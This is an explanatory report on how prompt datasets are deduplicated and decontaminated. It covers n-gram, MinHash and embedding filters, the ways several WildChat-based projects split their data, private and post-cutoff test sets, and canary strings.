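Suppose a builder collects the ten prompts below.

| No. | Prompt | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are a chemistry tutor. Never give the final answer. Ask one guiding question at a time. | Teacher's repository, open licence | Training |
| 2 | Prompt 1 in lower case, with extra spaces | Student's repository, no licence | Removed, same text as 1 |
| 3 | Prompt 1 with "Be patient." at the end | Marketplace | Removed, near-duplicate of 1 |
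| 4 | Prompt 1 with "physics" in place of "chemistry" | Teacher's repository | Training |
| 5 | Prompt 1 with "Always" in place of "Never" | Student's repository | Training |
| 6 | Teach me chemistry by asking questions one by one, and don't tell me the solution. | Chat log | Training |
| 7 | Summarise this article in three bullet points. | Prompt library | Test |
| 8 | Prompt 7, unchanged | The same library | Removed, same text as 7 |
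| 9 | If 3 pens cost $6, what do 5 pens cost? | Repository of maths problems | Removed from the test |
| 10 | Translate this email into French. | Prompt library | Training |

Normalising and hashing remove prompts 2 and 8. The builder keeps prompt 1 rather than prompt 2 because prompt 1 comes from the teacher's repository, which has a licence that allows reuse. The builder could not make this choice without the source records.

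The builder then compares 3-grams, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, and reads every pair that scores between 0.6 and 0.9. Prompt 3 scores 0.88 against prompt 1 and makes the same request, so the builder removes it. Prompts 4 and 5 each score 0.67 against prompt 1. The builder keeps both, since one is about another subject and the other reverses the instruction, but puts them in a group with prompt 1 because they share so much of its wording. Prompt 6 shares no 3-grams with the others. An embedding search returns it as a possible match, and the builder adds it to the group by hand.

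The seven remaining prompts form four groups. The builder puts the tutor group and prompt 10 in the training set, and prompts 7 and 9 in the test set. The builder then searches a public chat log, finds a message that contains the whole pen problem, and drops prompt 9.

In the published note, the builder would report collecting ten prompts, removing two that were identical to others after normalising and one near-duplicate, and dropping one test prompt because it had a match in a named chat log. This leaves five prompts for training and one for testing, which is too few for a real study, but the steps are the same for ten thousand. If the builder had drawn two of the original ten at random for testing, there would have been a 76% chance that at least one had an exact or near-duplicate in the training set.

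### How five projects cleaned WildChat

Real projects seldom follow every step, and their rules depend on what they need the prompts for. The five projects discussed here all used WildChat. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, built a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy emotional attachment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for the causes of models' unexpected behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to find prompts that make other models misbehave. The other two projects trained models to imitate users.

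| Rule | Project | What it misses | What it wrongly discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.85 | Huang and colleagues | Rewordings that score lower | Messages that differ in one important word |
| Keep at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters | Karvonen and colleagues | Copies with a new opening | Different requests after a long shared opening |
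| MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 | Li, Chowdhury and colleagues | Short prompts with one changed word | Different questions after long shared instructions |
| Remove prompts with any 7-gram that occurs over 100 times | Suh and colleagues | Prompts with fewer copies | Original requests that contain a common phrase |
| Keep each user's conversations in one set | *Flipping the Dialogue* | Prompts that several users pasted | Nothing |

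Huang and colleagues began with 1,047 candidate queries. Merging duplicates and applying the cosine rule left 368. They read these and removed some that were not in English and some similar queries that the rule had missed, leaving 322. The team had searched separately for ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the same query could turn up in several searches, so the initial drop does not measure WildChat's duplicate rate.

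Some of the discarded queries were probably not duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, only 60% to 85% of the sampled pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. Those pairs were programming problems compared using a different embedding model, so the error rate for Huang and colleagues could be higher or lower. Losing a few good queries did little harm, since they had 1.4 million English prompts to draw on.

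The 100-character rule targets automated prompts. Karvonen and colleagues found large families of near-identical requests from image-generation and data-labelling bots, and all the requests in a family begin the same way. Capping each family at five keeps some examples, but five near-identical prompts are enough to cause leakage between training and evaluation data. Of the first 5,000 prompts the team set aside for evaluation, 286 were also in its training data. The team excluded those 286, but other members of the same families could still have been in both sets. Assigning each family entirely to one set would have prevented this.

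Li, Chowdhury and colleagues used MinHash because a few users had contributed many similar prompts. They compared 5-grams. If these were five-word sequences, changing one word in the middle of a prompt lowers its similarity to the original below the 0.7 threshold unless the prompt has at least 33 words. Their shortest prompts had 128 characters, or roughly 20 to 25 words, so the filter would have missed many copies with small edits. It would also probably discard one of two prompts that share 150 words of instructions but end in unrelated 25-word questions.

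The 7-gram filter is by far the strictest, reducing 1,016,665 English conversations from the later WildChat release to 247,830, a loss of 76%. Unlike ordinary deduplication, it removes every copy of a prompt, including the first. "I want you to act as a" is exactly seven words long, so if it occurs more than 100 times, the filter removes every request containing it, even if the rest of the request is original.

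Suh and colleagues conclude from the large loss that repeated queries are very common in this release. They are probably right, but the size of the collection also matters. The same filter removed only 36% of the 474,405 conversations in the earlier release. A phrase found in one of every 5,000 conversations would appear about 95 times in the smaller collection and pass the filter, but about 203 times in the larger one and be filtered out. Setting the limit as a share of conversations would have made the two results easier to compare. A strict filter is defensible for training a model to imitate users, because plenty of data remained and pasted templates are poor examples of how people write. It would be a bad choice for studying what people ask chatbots to do.

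Splitting a dataset by user keeps each person's repeated prompts in the same set without deleting any, but a template that thousands of people have pasted can still appear in more than one set. *Flipping the Dialogue* identified users by their scrambled IP addresses and countries, and put 90% of each country's users in the training set and 5% in each of two other sets. Suh and colleagues also split by user. After removing the templates it had found and splitting by user, *Flipping the Dialogue* still measured a 7-gram overlap of 4.19% between the opening prompts in training and test. Some of that overlap is probably ordinary phrasing.

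The safest split would put all prompts that share a user or a near-duplicate group in the same set. This works only after the builder has dealt with the most common templates. Otherwise, the template found in 81,196 WildChat conversations could link a large share of the users into one group, all of which would have to go into one set.

### What a search of training data can't find

Model developers can search their own data on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. The search gave rare 8-grams more weight than common ones and required a closer match for short test items, which should reduce false alarms on stock phrases. Matches appeared in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data.

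A small share of training data can match a much larger share of a test, as in the Tülu 3 team's search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares data from the later stages of training with 30 benchmarks. The developers used two similarity measures to find possible matches and a language model to check each one. They removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

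Word matching misses nearly all paraphrases. *Soft Contamination* applied decontamination methods from published model reports to semantic duplicates it had found in Olmo 3's training data. The best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates of Codeforces problems. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP exercises. These figures may somewhat understate how well the methods work, because Olmo's developers had already removed some matches and left the harder cases behind.

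The missed duplicates can raise test scores. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 examples in 10,000 were reworded test items with worked answers. Scores on other items from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. An embedding search can find such duplicates, but it takes a lot of computation. The researchers needed about two days on eight high-end processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which included the data for Olmo 3's later training stages but only 1% of its pretraining data.

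Outside evaluators can't search the data of most leading models because the companies keep it private. Finding no copies of a benchmark's prompts in WildChat and Olmo's data is mildly reassuring about other models, since many developers use the same public sources, but a company's own collection could still contain a copy. The result also goes out of date as people copy the benchmark.

### New and private prompts

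Writing new prompts avoids existing copies, and keeping them private prevents new ones. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, publishes its methods, results and some examples but withholds its test sentences and scoring guides, so outsiders can't check the quality of the test items. The items also aren't fully private, because testing a model means sending them to the company that runs it. Not all companies offer terms that forbid training on the items or storing them, but the benchmark's makers use such terms when they are available.

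*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of calculations in medical physics, uses a program to generate its 1,200 test items from a secret key. If the items leak, the makers can generate a new set from a new key. They have also published a hash that depends on the items' numerical values. The hash doesn't reveal the items, but if the makers release them, anyone can use it to confirm that those values haven't changed. Replacing leaked items this way suits calculations, where new numbers make a new problem. It would be much harder to generate new system prompts or realistic requests for advice. Developers can also still train a model on similar problems from the public development set.

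A private test set can still contain public prompts. Huang and colleagues released their 969 single-message queries in May 2026 and withheld 229 longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out four months later, did better than the other models on both sets, and the researchers conclude that this progress is not limited to the public queries. However, the withheld conversations also come from WildChat, which anyone can download. Only the team's choice of conversations and its labels remain secret. The result is still good evidence that the two models did not simply memorise the published benchmark. Training on the logged conversations would also be unlikely to help, because the team chose them for containing bad replies from ChatGPT.

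Private tests also make decontamination harder, because developers can't remove copies of prompts they have never seen. If the prompts came from public sources, a developer may train on them by accident. This is the strongest reason to write private prompts from scratch.

### Prompts dated after training

Researchers can also use material from after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Karvonen and colleagues did this to test whether language models could guess the causes of four odd behaviours described in a 2026 paper. They chose Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose cutoffs came before the paper, so the models could not have memorised its answers. However, such a test excludes newer models, and more of its material becomes too old with each new release.

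A public prompt can be much older than the release that contains it. After Suh and colleagues removed repeats from the later WildChat release, 2,869,082 conversations remained, and 758,979 of them (26%) were also in the earlier release. A researcher who dated every conversation by the later release would treat these as newer than they are. Using the time of each conversation would correct this, but would not reveal that a user had pasted in a prompt from two years earlier. Many new messages on Chatbot Arena, for example, resemble older ones. A recent date is therefore most useful when the researcher also searches older collections and drops any prompt with a match.

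### Marker strings

Some benchmarks include a marker, often called a canary string. Developers can search for this unique series of characters and exclude any document containing it. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own so that a filter for the original would catch them too. *MedPhysBench* puts a marker in every item.

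A marker works only if developers filter for it. The post reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, which suggests that their training data included documents containing it. This doesn't prove that the models were trained on the test items, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about benchmarks. Google has confirmed that it searches for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering by marker. According to the post, this method is weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google did not think to include. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the method is stronger because it also catches questions that people have quoted without the marker.

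Both have a point, and a developer could easily do both. For benchmarks made from public prompts, though, the commenter's argument matters more. If a benchmark includes the chemistry tutor prompt, its makers can mark their own file but not the copies in the teacher's and student's repositories. Someone who copies one prompt out of the benchmark will probably leave the marker behind too. Markers protect the benchmark as a whole file, but most of the copying described in earlier sections happens one prompt at a time.

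### Who can act

Li and colleagues, who studied prompt libraries on GitHub, call on developers to use automatic duplicate checks, audit their prompts regularly and document where they came from. They also recommend a standard, machine-readable format for recording each prompt's author, intended use and context. Only 5 of the 67 prompt collections in their study credited authors.

Repositories could easily check for duplicates whenever someone contributes a prompt. This would mostly catch repetition within a single repository, and removing it would make the list tidier but have little effect on contamination. Recording where prompts came from would be more useful to researchers, who could then trace copies between repositories. It would help even if only a few very large repositories did it, because they hold most of the prompts. But their maintainers have little reason to make the effort,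 and they can't reconstruct the origin of prompts contributed anonymously years ago.

Dataset builders are in the best position to remove copies and record where prompts came from. They see many repositories at once, so they can find copies that no single maintainer would notice. Their software already handles each prompt's address and date when it downloads the file, so saving this information takes almost no extra work. A builder who merges existing datasets should keep the earlier records and add to them, so that later users can find and remove everything that came from a particular benchmark or log.

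Evaluators can't control who copies their prompts, but they can avoid the most popular ones and report how they checked the rest. An evaluator who needs public prompts for realism could add a smaller set of new, private prompts that test the same skill, and publish both scores. Only the developer of a closed model can search all of its training data. Developers could help by reporting how many of each benchmark's items had a match in their training data and what rule they used to find matches.
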